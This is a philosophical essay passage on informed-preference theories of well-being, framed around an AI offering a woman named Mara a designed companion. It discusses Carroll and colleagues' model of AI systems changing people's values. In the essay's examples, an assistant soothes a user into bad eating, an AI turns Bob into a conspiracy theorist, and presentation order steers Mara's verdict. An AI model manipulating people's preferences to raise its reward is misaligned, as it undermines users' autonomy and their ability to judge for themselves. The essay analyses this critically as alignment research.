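Theories of idealised preferences give the usual reason for counting the companion as something Mara prefers, although she has never thought of it. *Subjectivism and Idealization*, by the philosopher David Sobel (2009), gives two simple cases. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. A man has no wish to eat pineapple, but would love it if he tried it. Their actual desires are a poor guide to what would benefit them, and the desires they would have if they knew more are a better one.

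According to a full-information theory, these idealised preferences make an outcome good for a person, and aren't merely a sign that it is good. The companion could then be good for Mara before anyone has thought of it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

### Versions of the theory

Philosophers disagree about how much the informed person has to know. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) describes as roughly the fullest possible correction by facts and logic. Rosati (1995) notes that Brandt required only the information available to the person, and that fairly obvious objections to his version made requiring full information a natural next step.

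Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. These conditions include full imaginative acquaintance, which means picturing a thing well enough to know what it would be like. To value something, for Lewis, is to want to want it, so a smoker who wants cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them.

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) uses Lewis's theory to argue that some of our values may lie beyond our present reach. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophy, and people may be equally unable to form a realistic idea of life with much greater capacities. Bostrom compares the difficulty to picturing a 200-dimensional sphere, which people lack the brainpower to do. He doesn't mean that such a life would involve ideas no language could express. If we would want to want such a life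 once we were perfectly acquainted with it, it is already one of our values, and exploring it wouldn't require us to give up the values we have. Bostrom's *Human Genetic Enhancements* lists among the possibilities love "stronger, purer, and more secure than any human being has yet harbored", which is close to what the AI is offering Mara.

Bostrom's argument shows that the companion could be a value for Mara even though she doesn't want it now. But the argument gives her no reason to think the companion is one, because she might just as well find it repellent once she was acquainted with it.

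In Peter Railton's version, which Murphy (1999) quotes, the informed self is an adviser, and a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she considered her present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. A fully informed Mara might want to spend her evenings on extremely hard mathematics, which would be no use to the actual Mara. Railton avoids this problem by asking what the informed Mara would want for the actual one, who has a brother, a job and trouble sleeping.

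In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky turned a similar idea into a proposal for AI. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of the solar system or paperclips but clearly wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

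Yudkowsky also describes two ways there might be no clear wish to find. One is spread, where the extrapolation could come out differently depending on chance or on things the AI can't compute. The other is muddle, where a person's wishes conflict, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. If there is too much of either, a young AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer, or shut down safely rather than guess.

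He changed his mind about part of the proposal before he finished the essay. He decided that the AI should use extrapolated volition only as a starting point, to ask what people wanted to replace it with. He came to treat his rule that a distant self's "no" should count for more than its "yes" as a guess about what would make the world a nice place to live. He also guessed that the AI should set a few background rules that people can understand, and shouldn't optimise every detail of individual lives. An AI that followed that second guess wouldn't design Mara's companion.

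### Whether one judge could compare the lives

To say whether Mara would prefer life with the companion, an informed Mara has to compare it with other lives. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could make this comparison. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, lays out the argument as a series of options. If someone comparing the lives only reads about them, she misses what can be learned only by living them. If she lives them one after another, she either remembers the earlier ones or forgets them.

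Remembering earlier lives changes how a person experiences later ones. Someone who remembers forty lives can't find out what it is like to have only one, or what first love is like for a person who has never lost anybody. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each one properly. But she judges each life separately, from inside it, and these judgments may conflict.

Some comparisons are easy, though Mara's isn't. A commenter on Gwern's post points out that we can know a day spent reading a good book is better than a day under attack from angry baboons without living through both. One reply was that being able to settle some cases doesn't mean being able to settle all of them.

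Gwern replies that the judge can be allowed to make mistakes, so she can manage with partial information and an imperfect memory. This would be sensible if her verdict were only evidence of what is good for Mara. But in a full-information theory, the verdict is what makes a life good for Mara, so there is nothing else for it to be wrong about. Allowing for mistakes requires a further standard, such as an even better judge, and Sobel's objection applies to that judge too.

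Another commenter suggests accepting that some lives can't be ranked. If some well-informed Maras would recommend the companion and others wouldn't, there may be no fact about which life is better for her, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This seems the most defensible response to Sobel. The theory still works for lives that every informed self would rank the same way, but the AI can't assume that Mara is choosing between such lives.

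### How much the judge would have to know

Loeb's objections, as Gwern summarises them, are more practical. Learning enough could take lifetimes, and each new piece of information could change the verdict. Murphy suggests that a theory with a more modest requirement might avoid such criticisms. Brandt's theory requires less because it counts only the science of a person's own day, but Loeb thinks this makes what is good for her depend implausibly on when she lives. In 1930, for example, few people knew that smoking causes lung cancer. A smoker with all the knowledge of 1930 might have wanted to keep smoking, but it would be odd to conclude that smoking was good for him.

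Brandt's requirement would work even less well for Mara, because the AI has most of the information about her companion. If only the facts available to her matter, the companion could count as good for her because the AI withheld information.

Gwern answers that Loeb treats human limits as limits on every possible mind. Human psychology is only one of the kinds that physics allows, and a powerful enough mind could learn in an afternoon what would take Mara many lifetimes. That deals with the problem of time, but such a mind might have very little in common with Mara.

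### Whether the informed self speaks for Mara

To remember and compare all the lives she could lead, Mara would need a far larger memory and powers of imagination that nobody has. These would probably change her character, and Rosati asks why the changed Mara should have authority over the actual one.

Even an ordinary education can replace some of a person's interests. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a large grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules will eventually settle. If education turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it isn't obvious that he had wanted to know about the grid all along.

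In one extreme thought experiment, a man's fully informed self has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. This larger self can't fully explain why, but says it is a bit like happiness. The man would rather have a world of happy puppies, which his larger self tells him would be a terrible mistake. The man can't tell whether his larger self understands something precious that he can't, or has become an alien with different tastes.

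Conitzer's doubt about his council on what ants would want applies here too. Sand isn't fragile just because someone can melt it into fragile glass. Similarly, an AI might be able to rebuild Mara into someone who loves the companion, but that would show very little about what Mara loves.

Bostrom discusses whether an enhanced person would still be the same person, and compares this to an old worry that a soul might lose so much on the way to heaven that someone else arrives. He thinks people could gain a good deal of intelligence, memory and emotional sensitivity without ceasing to exist, if most of what they already are survives. This is plausible, but being the same person isn't enough to give the enhanced person's preferences authority over the current person's. A girl of sixteen will be the same person at sixty, and she can still ask why she should adopt a sixty-year-old's tastes now.

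Railton's version helps because Mara takes advice from her informed self and doesn't have to become her. People often take advice from doctors who are nothing like them, but they rely on the doctor to care about their health, and an informed self might not care much about a simpler one. Sobel even suggests that the informed self might despise the actual person enough to wish her dead, which Gwern dismisses as attributing human weaknesses to an ideal judge. A theorist could specify that the adviser cares about Mara, but would then have to say what caring about her involves. That requires some idea of what is good for her, which the theory was meant to explain.

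### When accurate descriptions disagree

The philosopher David Velleman objects that the informed self's verdict will depend on how the information is presented to her. The same facts can move a person differently in a table, a story or a film, and the facts alone don't determine which form she should get.

Sobel's 2009 paper contains a good reply to this objection, although he was answering a different one. The philosopher David Enoch had asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good would idealise those desires. In his analogy, it makes sense to put new batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and new batteries would be pointless. Sobel answers that the informed self needs an accurate understanding of what each option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice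 cream someone likes best. The taster might clean her palate between flavours, be equally hungry each time, and try the flavours in different orders in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first. The person who designs the test doesn't need to know which flavour she will prefer.

This gives Mara a good reason to reject some presentations. A film that makes the companion seem like a human husband, for example, misleads her about what she would be getting. But two accurate presentations can still lead her to different verdicts.

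Suppose the AI could give Mara whatever powers of imagination she needed, and it had ten things to tell her. Two matter most. One is an ordinary Tuesday in the sixth year, which she would imagine fully enough to know what it was like. The other is how the companion works, including how it predicts her moods and decides what to say.

If Mara learns about the Tuesday first, the companion's tenderness moves her. When she later learns how the companion works, it bothers her no more than learning about the hormones involved in human love, and she accepts. If she learns how it works first, the same tenderness looks like a technique for managing her, and she refuses. Either way, she ends up knowing the same ten things and believing nothing false. Each Mara can also explain where the other went wrong. The one who accepts thinks the technical details put the other off, as a first dissection can disgust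 a medical student. The one who refuses thinks the other got attached before she understood what the companion was.

The AI could tell her the ten things in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. If her verdict depends only on which of the two important things comes first, she accepts in exactly half of them. Varying the order, as the ice-cream tester does, would reveal that her verdicts conflict but wouldn't resolve the conflict.

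### Choosing between idealisations

Both Maras have full information, so someone could try to decide between them by adding more ideal conditions. The judge might also have to be calm, or empathetic, or prefer simple principles to strong feelings about particular cases. These are reasonable requirements, but choosing them is a value judgement. The facts about the companion don't show that a calm mood is better than a passionate one for judging love.

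Mara could use her current standards to pick the conditions herself, but she may be as torn about them as she is about the companion. She would also be giving more authority to her views about how to decide than to everything else she cares about. If her favourite procedure led to the conclusion that she should stop caring about her brother, she could sensibly decide that the procedure was flawed. Other people might choose procedures that made their present beliefs permanent before they had learned much.

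The claim that these people would choose better procedures if they were better informed depends on a procedure for informing them, and almost any procedure can win the approval of the person it produces. If the AI brainwashed Mara into loving the companion, she might well remember it as the moment she finally saw clearly.

Yudkowsky faces the same difficulty, because he wants the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated. He accepts that programmers have to choose the first procedure, which the AI can then use to work out a better one. Different reasonable starting points might all lead to the same final procedure, or they might lead to several, each the best by its own standard. Nobody knows which would happen. If they all led to the same one, the programmers' choice among them wouldn't matter much.

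Mara's informed selves might agree on a lot even if they don't all give the same answer. Hardly any of them would want her to spend her life eating bricks, and an AI could safely rely on that. But Mara needs help with a life unlike any other, and her informed selves seem most likely to disagree about such a life. She could still consult them as she would several wise friends, but she would then be deciding which of them to listen to, so they couldn't give her a standard that was already fixed.

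### Whether the AI discovers her preference or makes it

Mara accepts in only 50% of the orders, so her answer mostly reflects how the AI informed her, as with the twenty introductions she could ask it to try. Suppose it starts with the Tuesday, gets a yes, and tells her that this is what she wants when fully informed. That is true, but the AI couldn't avoid knowing beforehand which order would get a yes, whereas the designer of the ice-cream test can avoid knowing who will win.

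Even that percentage depends on which ways of informing her the AI counts as reasonable. If the AI decided that people should always get to know someone before studying how that someone works, every remaining order would put the Tuesday first, and the percentage would rise from 50% to 100%.

One proposal for learning human preferences counts only those that people form in reasonable situations, because drugs or brain surgery could make someone endorse almost anything. Under this proposal, the AI shouldn't influence which situations count as reasonable. This would protect Mara from brainwashing, but it doesn't settle which of two honest explanations she should hear first.

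Creating a preference in someone isn't always wrong. A woman who moves to Lisbon for a job might come to love fado, though she would have loved something else in Oslo. Her love of fado is genuine, but she hadn't wanted it all along. An AI that created Mara's preference couldn't truthfully say that she had wanted the outcome all along either.

As a precaution, Mara can choose the order before the AI tells her what it has forecast, and she may have her own reasons for preferring one. For example, if she always asks how an estate agent gets paid before looking at a flat, she might want to hear how the companion works first.

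### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that alignment researchers rely too heavily on preferences. They criticise a group of four claims, which they call the preferentist approach:

- People act roughly as though they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a number for each outcome can represent.
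- Rational agents, including AIs, maximise expected utility.
- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI that serves several people should do the same with their combined preferences.

Part of their objection is that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean. A ranking that puts life with the companion above Mara's present life is the same whether she made it out of love or loneliness. They also argue that some values may have no common scale. One Mara gives more weight to tenderness and the other to not having anyone manage her, and if these can't be weighed against each other, the two Maras may never agree, however much they learn. They add that a rational person needn't maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

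In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) offers a qualified defence of the view that people's welfare depends on satisfying their informed preferences. This needn't conflict with what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say about alignment, because what is good for someone and what an AI should aim at are separate questions. For example, a doctor can believe that a patient's good depends on the patient's informed preferences and still follow professional standards when they talk.

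Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that fit their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and want everyone with a stake to negotiate those standards. This may only replace one problem with another. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, says that under a similar proposal, people no longer have to find the right values but have to define a fair process instead.

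That may still be an easier problem, because people have a lot of experience with roles. No human has ever filled the companion's role, so it is unclear what standards the companion should meet. But the AI that offers Mara the companion is acting as her adviser, and people already expect advisers to mention anything that might change a client's mind. By that standard, the AI should tell her that she would have refused if it had begun by explaining how the companion works.

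## Outcomes that change the person who judges them

Mara's informed selves may disagree, so she might prefer to rely on her later judgement. After ten years with the companion, she will know from experience what that life is like. But those years may also have changed what she cares about.

L. A. Paul's 2014 book opens with an extreme case in which people can choose to become vampires. Everyone who has done so is glad, and they say the life is wonderful in a way no human could understand. The change is irreversible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can say beforehand how it would alter them. The mystery box seemed clearly worth opening because everyone who had opened it was glad. The vampires say they are glad too, but the bite may have changed what they count as good.

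### Three reasons to be glad afterwards

A new vampire might have learned something true, such as that the night is beautiful and humans sleep through it. In this example, she always cared about beauty, and after the change she knows where to find more of it.

The vampire might also have adapted to what she has, and stopped wanting to eat breakfast in the sun because she never can again. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about wants that shift to fit the available options in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from Aesop's fable about a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

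A person who becomes a vampire and is glad of it may approve because the bite altered her so that she would. A drug that made people love whatever situation they were in would make vampires glad to be vampires and prisoners glad to be in prison, so her approval alone doesn't show that the change was good for her.

The vampires would say the same thing in all three cases, but their testimony would be much stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Suppose Mara thinks a vampire's life is equally likely to be good or bad for the person living it. If vampires judge only by what they have learned, perhaps 90% would be glad of a good life and 20% of a bad one. Meeting one glad vampire should then raise her confidence that the life is good from 50% to about 82% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2)). If vampires adapt so well that 60% would be glad even of a bad life, her confidence should rise only to 60%. If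 the bite makes everyone glad whether the life is good or bad, her confidence should stay at 50% however many glad vampires she meets.

Unanimous approval is therefore a little suspicious, since a new way of life usually disappoints somebody. But the calculation assumes that a life can be good or bad for someone whether or not she approves of it. If approval is all that matters, altering people so that they approve is as good a way to benefit them as any other, and for a powerful AI it might be the easiest.

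Mara is particularly likely to adapt. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected option less. This happens most when their original preferences were weak or uncertain, and Mara has no preference about the companion. When something is going badly, people also tend to persist with it because of what they have already put into it.

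Adapting can be good, as when a pianist injures her hand and comes to love teaching. It would be cruel to tell her that her new love doesn't count. But her contentment doesn't show that the injury was good for her, or that anyone should injure other pianists.

Some observations could help distinguish the three explanations. If people who wanted to become vampires but missed the chance are as glad as the vampires, the gladness probably reflects how well people adapt, as with the academics who were about equally happy with or without a permanent post. If vampires can tell a good vampire life from a bad one, the bite hasn't made them approve of everything. Mara could also ask the AI what would have to happen for her later self to call the companion a mistake. If the AI can't describe any realistic way that could happen, her approval is guaranteed and so isn't evidence that the life is good.

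### Better off as judged by themselves

Governments and employers sometimes steer people's choices, for example by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. A common defence is that this makes people better off as judged by themselves, a standard the legal scholar Cass Sunstein helped to popularise. In *As Judged By Themselves* (2019), he and Paul point out that this standard gives two answers when the choice changes people's preferences, one based on their old preferences and one on their new ones.

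Suppose Mara would see much less of her friends if she lived with the companion. Today she thinks that would make her worse off, but after ten years she would think she was better off, because she would no longer miss them. Both judgements are Mara's own, so an instruction to respect her judgement doesn't specify which one the AI should follow.

Mara might later be glad of her choice whether she accepts or refuses. Her later judgement would then support either option, so it couldn't help her choose.

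The later self knows more, but she may not be a better judge. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) begins with a joke in which an angel offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom, then says she should have taken the money. Her later judgement deserves some weight because wisdom made her a better judge. With the vampires and the companion, nobody knows whether the change improves the judge or only makes her easier to please.

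### A model in which actions change the person's values

When an outcome changes the person who judges it, an AI designer needs to decide whether the AI should serve that person's earlier or later judgement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and happily, and she approves of what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she gave the instructions.

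Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts in steps. At each step the system takes an action, its situation changes, and it receives a reward set by a reward function. Designers look for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. The reward function normally stays fixed.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, an AI's actions can change how a person evaluates actions. They call everything that affects this evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, the person's cognitive state, written θ. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores actions even in situations the person would face only after changing. Someone can therefore have a view today about how the AI should treat the person she might become.

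A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total of R_θ over all the steps. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the AI could bring about. The AI can follow a policy that all the person's possible selves would pick unless the situation is normatively ambiguous, in which case somebody has to decide whose scores count.

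Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. By his natural values, doing nothing is worth 10 per step and showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100. By his influenced values, doing nothing is worth −100 and showing them is worth 100. Over ten steps, the totals are:

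| What the AI does | By his natural values | By his influenced values | By his values at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows him conspiracy theories | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always shows him conspiracy theories | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Bob's natural values favour the top row and his influenced values favour the bottom one, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. An AI that adds up his satisfaction moment by moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He loses 100 at the first step, while he still has his natural values, and gains 100 at every step after that. Over *H* steps, always influencing him is worth

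−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200,

while doing nothing is worth 10*H*. Influencing him is worse over two steps (0 against 20) but better over three (100 against 30).

The same thing can happen with numbers other than Bob's. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of values and can't go back after changing. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than before it, then over a long enough period it does best by changing the person. A companion that lasts forty years gives an AI a long time to make up for any reward it loses while changing Mara.

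A defender of adding up satisfaction might let natural Bob block the change by scoring life as a conspiracy theorist much lower than −100, if it is so terrible. Influenced Bob could then raise his own score to bring the change about, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that both selves measure value on the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

### Keeping to the person's first values

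An alternative is for the AI to go by the values Bob had at the start. If he disliked conspiracy theories then, the AI doesn't draw him into them. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him that way, and would try to draw him back in if he came to see through the theories. Asking him again every year might not help, because by then he would say that he wanted to stay as he was.

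Developers do something similar when they train a system on a fixed record of what people liked. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, object that such a record can't respond to the system the way its users do. After a year with the companion, Mara may no longer match the model the AI built from her old messages.

Judging outcomes by a person's original values doesn't even stop the AI from changing those values. In another of Carroll's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The AI motivates him to become one, and he then finds he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still acts on his original ambition, which he no longer has.

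### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the AI.

| Objective | How the AI scores a policy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's values at each step | The AI gains by changing Bob |
| Final reward | By the values the person ends up with | The AI gains by creating values that are easy to satisfy |
| Initial reward | By the values the person starts with | It can lock in bad values, or push Derek into poetry |
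| Natural shifts reward | By the values the person would probably have had at each step without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the person's values at each step, but only among policies that leave those values developing as they would have without the AI | In most of the examples, the AI can only do nothing |
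| Myopic reward | By the person's present values, looking one step ahead | The AI picks clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick them, and pursuing them can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | By every set of values the person could come to have, allowing only policies that all of them rank at least as high as doing nothing | The AI may only be able to do nothing |

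Telling Mara that she will treasure the companion appeals to her final values. An AI that maximised final reward would influence Bob even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward.

A designer could try to limit an AI's influence on people by making it plan less far ahead. This rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded only much later. But the AI would also fail to account for the delayed harms of its influence, such as readers losing trust in a site full of clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period reliably removes the problem.

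They find that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they would be. But the model already assumes that the AI knows every reward function the person could have and how its actions would change which one the person has, so making the AI better at predicting Mara would not remove the difficulty.

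### The same numbers in a better story

Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. She then wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

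These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would be appalled if an AI turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, yet any objective based only on the numbers must score the two cases the same.

Someone could object that the scores leave out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but they doubt that designers could ever get everything relevant into the scores. Their model can't directly represent a person's view about moving from one set of values to another, and this omission seems especially important. Mara might be happy to grow fond of the companion by living with it but unwilling to have the AI produce the same fondness by playing on her fear of being alone, even though both routes could lead to identical final values.

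### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, is a kind of vote among a person's past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a value to each option, the person gives each self a weight, and she chooses the option with the highest weighted total. If she doesn't know what her future self will value, she uses probabilities based on how other people's preferences changed.

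Suppose that, compared with refusing, accepting the companion is worth −30 to Mara's present self and +80 to her later self. If the later self has weight *w* and the present self has the rest, accepting is worth

80*w* − 30(1 − *w*) = 110*w* − 30,

which is positive if *w* is above about 0.27. Giving the two selves equal weight would lead her to accept.

This seems a reasonable way to plan for retirement, where nobody has designed the later self's tastes, but it is dangerous if the AI can influence them. If the AI can make later Mara devoted enough to value the companion at +800, she should accept whenever *w* is above about 0.036. Pettigrew proposes a way of putting different selves' values on a common scale, which might stop one self from determining the decision just by using bigger numbers. But even with the later score capped at +100, a weight of 0.24 would be enough for her to accept,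 and the AI would still gain by making her devoted enough to reach the cap.

Paul objects that Pettigrew's method has a person balance the interests of her future selves much as she would balance those of other people, when these selves are supposed to be her. Paul also objects that the method requires comparisons between selves that may be very hard to make. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult.

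The philosopher R. A. Briggs suggests counting the preferences a person actually has during her life, without favouring her present ones, and excluding those she would have had if things had gone differently. That works for decisions that don't affect her future preferences. But whether Mara ever has a preference for the companion depends on whether she accepts it, so she can't tell which preferences are the actual ones until she has chosen.

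Someone might refuse to give a future self any weight. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. His request sounds admirable, but a young bigot could make the same request about his tolerant older self. In studies that the encyclopedia reviews, people thought that changes in moral character altered a person most, and they saw changes for the worse as more drastic than changes for the better. So "that wouldn't be me any more" may partly mean that the change would be bad, in which case it can't be an independent reason for thinking so.

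### How the change came about

If a person's values before and after a change can't settle whether the change was good, perhaps how it happened can. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) tries to use economics to separate benign changes from manipulation. An externality is an effect on other people that prices don't reflect, such as smoke from a factory. People near the factory can still say how much they mind the smoke. In what Perrier calls a manipulation externality, one party alters how another's preferences form, which changes how much they mind what is done to them. He counts a change as benign if it comes from the person's own learning or from public information.

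This gives the right answer for Bob if the AI feeds him falsehoods that only he sees. Its answer for Mara is less clear. Everything she learns from living with the companion is in some sense her own learning, but the AI designed the life she is learning from. Perrier requires the learning to be "admissible", and the answer in hard cases depends on what counts as admissible.

Chang draws a different distinction, between being changed by what follows from a choice, as military training changes a recruit, and changing oneself by the act of choosing. A plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to volunteer in a war zone may become a different person by making that commitment. Chang thinks a commitment can give someone reasons she didn't have before. On this view, deciding to build a life with the companion is something Mara does, while finding after five years that she can't do without it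 is something that happens to her. But an AI that predicts her well could also steer her towards the commitment, so it matters what led her to make it.

Another test is whether the method still works when the person knows about it. A piano teacher can tell a pupil, "In two years you'll hear things in this music that you can't hear now, and you'll love it more," and the lessons will work just as well. Flattery usually stops working once the flatterer explains it. Mara could ask the AI how it expects the companion to change her, and by what means. If the method would stop working once explained, she has a good reason to refuse. If it would still work, that is only mildly reassuring, because a drug that makes people fall in love would also work on someone who knew what it did.

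Kanwal and Tran don't rely on a single test. They propose that an AI should pursue a person's well-being only in ways that meet five constraints:

- It shouldn't create too much lasting conflict between her momentary wants, practical goals, commitments and deeper values.
- At the end of the period, she should endorse how things went.
- It should limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences from where they would have gone otherwise.
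- It shouldn't make her more mistaken about facts that shape what she wants.
- The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The endorsement constraint alone would have the same weakness as final reward, because the AI has changed the person who endorses the result. The other constraints are meant to stop the AI from exploiting this, and they would rule out some crude methods, such as lying to Mara about the companion. But they wouldn't clearly rule out either of the two orders of explanation that led her to opposite verdicts, because both left her with only true beliefs.

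A stranger problem with the limit on influence is that a mild, lasting change can count as more influence than a large one that passes. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between a person's preferences and what they would have been without the influence, and add up that gap over time. If the companion shifts Mara's preferences by one unit for forty years, and the AI measures the gap once a year, the total is 40. A shift of 20 units that wears off after a year totals only 20. Kanwal and Tran also cap the gap at each moment and describe this as a limit on speed, but as written it limits how far her preferences have moved, however slowly they changed.

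Love could break limits on how much a person may change. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how it changes someone in small steps, from a smile to coffee to dinner, none of which is transformative. After several decades, she may have become someone she could never have imagined. Few people would want a rule against that. So the size of a change doesn't show whether it is legitimate, though a limit on size might still be a sensible precaution with an AI that nobody fully trusts. Kanwal and Tran say that deciding which changes are improvements requires a value judgement.

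### Acting only where the selves agree

ParetoUD is designed to avoid that judgement. It first keeps only the policies that every reachable self rates at least as highly as doing nothing. From these it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. The AI can still change people, as a good teacher does, as long as none of their reachable selves would rather it had done nothing.

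In both Bob's case and Diana's, this means doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran expect the same result in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that if nothing an AI could do is clearly good for every version of a person who might result, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build that AI.

The rule might forbid a superhuman AI from doing almost anything, because every self the AI *could* bring about gets a veto, including ones it doesn't intend to create. If the AI could turn Mara into someone who hated music, that possible Mara could veto music lessons. The rule therefore allows an AI to do less for people as its ability to change them grows. A designer could fix this by counting only the selves Mara might reach in legitimate ways, but deciding which ways are legitimate requires the value judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

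The rule can also be too permissive if the AI treats a missing preference as indifference. Present Mara has no view about the companion, so the AI might record that accepting and refusing are worth the same to her. The companion would then pass the rule if all her other possible selves liked it. But someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee has considered both, whereas Mara hasn't been able to consider the companion.

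Mara does have views about some of the ways she might change. She could write down today that she wouldn't mind becoming quieter or losing interest in her job, but that she would be alarmed if she stopped phoning her brother or became unable to imagine leaving. Her brother could keep the list and read it back to her after a year. By then she might disagree with parts of it and have good reasons, but she would at least have to explain them to someone the companion hadn't changed. The list wouldn't help with changes she hadn't thought of when she wrote it.

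## Designed experiences and designed companions

Mara could make another list, about the companion itself. She may be sure that she doesn't want one that reports her conversations to the company that made it. She can understand this from a description and object to it, even though she can't picture life with the companion.

### The experience machine

The best-known judgement of this kind is about a machine that can give a person any experience she likes, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether people should plug in for life, and assumed that nearly everyone would say no. They wouldn't need to imagine the experiences first, because they would object that there was no actual novel or friend.

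Philosophers usually use this example to argue against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us in itself. If hedonism is true, whether the companion is good for Mara depends only on how pleasant it would make her life, which she can't judge. If other things matter too, she may be able to judge some of them now.

Surveys support Nozick's guess that people would refuse to plug in, but their reasons are less clear. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reviews several surveys, including one by Dan Weijers in which only 16% of 79 people said they would plug in. But people might refuse because they suspect that the machine will break down, or because they would be abandoning their families. They might also prefer the life they are used to, which psychologists call status quo bias when there is no good reason for it.

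Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by asking students whether they would leave a simulated life, instead of whether they would enter one. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger apologises for a mix-up, explains that their entire life has been a computer program, and asks if they want to be unplugged. De Brigard told one group that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87% preferred to stay in the machine. He told another group that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half still preferred to stay. If people cared about reality above everything else, nearly all of the second group should have left.

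Each group had only 24 students, so the true figure for Monaco could easily be anywhere between 30% and 70%. Rowland also points out that De Brigard reversed the status quo rather than removing it, since the machine is now the life people are used to. A preference for the familiar isn't always a bias. Weijers (2018), in *Experience machine experiments*, describes Basil Smith's suggestion that people who stay may be holding on to relationships they value, which would be sensible.

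Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to build a fairer case. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best times were in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he will forget having chosen. About 55% of 82 people said the machine would be better for him, roughly 40 points above the original 16%. Removing distracting details accounted for about 16 of those points, asking about a stranger for 12, and making the two lives equally familiar for another 12. Preference for the status quo therefore explains some refusals, but less than a third of the difference.

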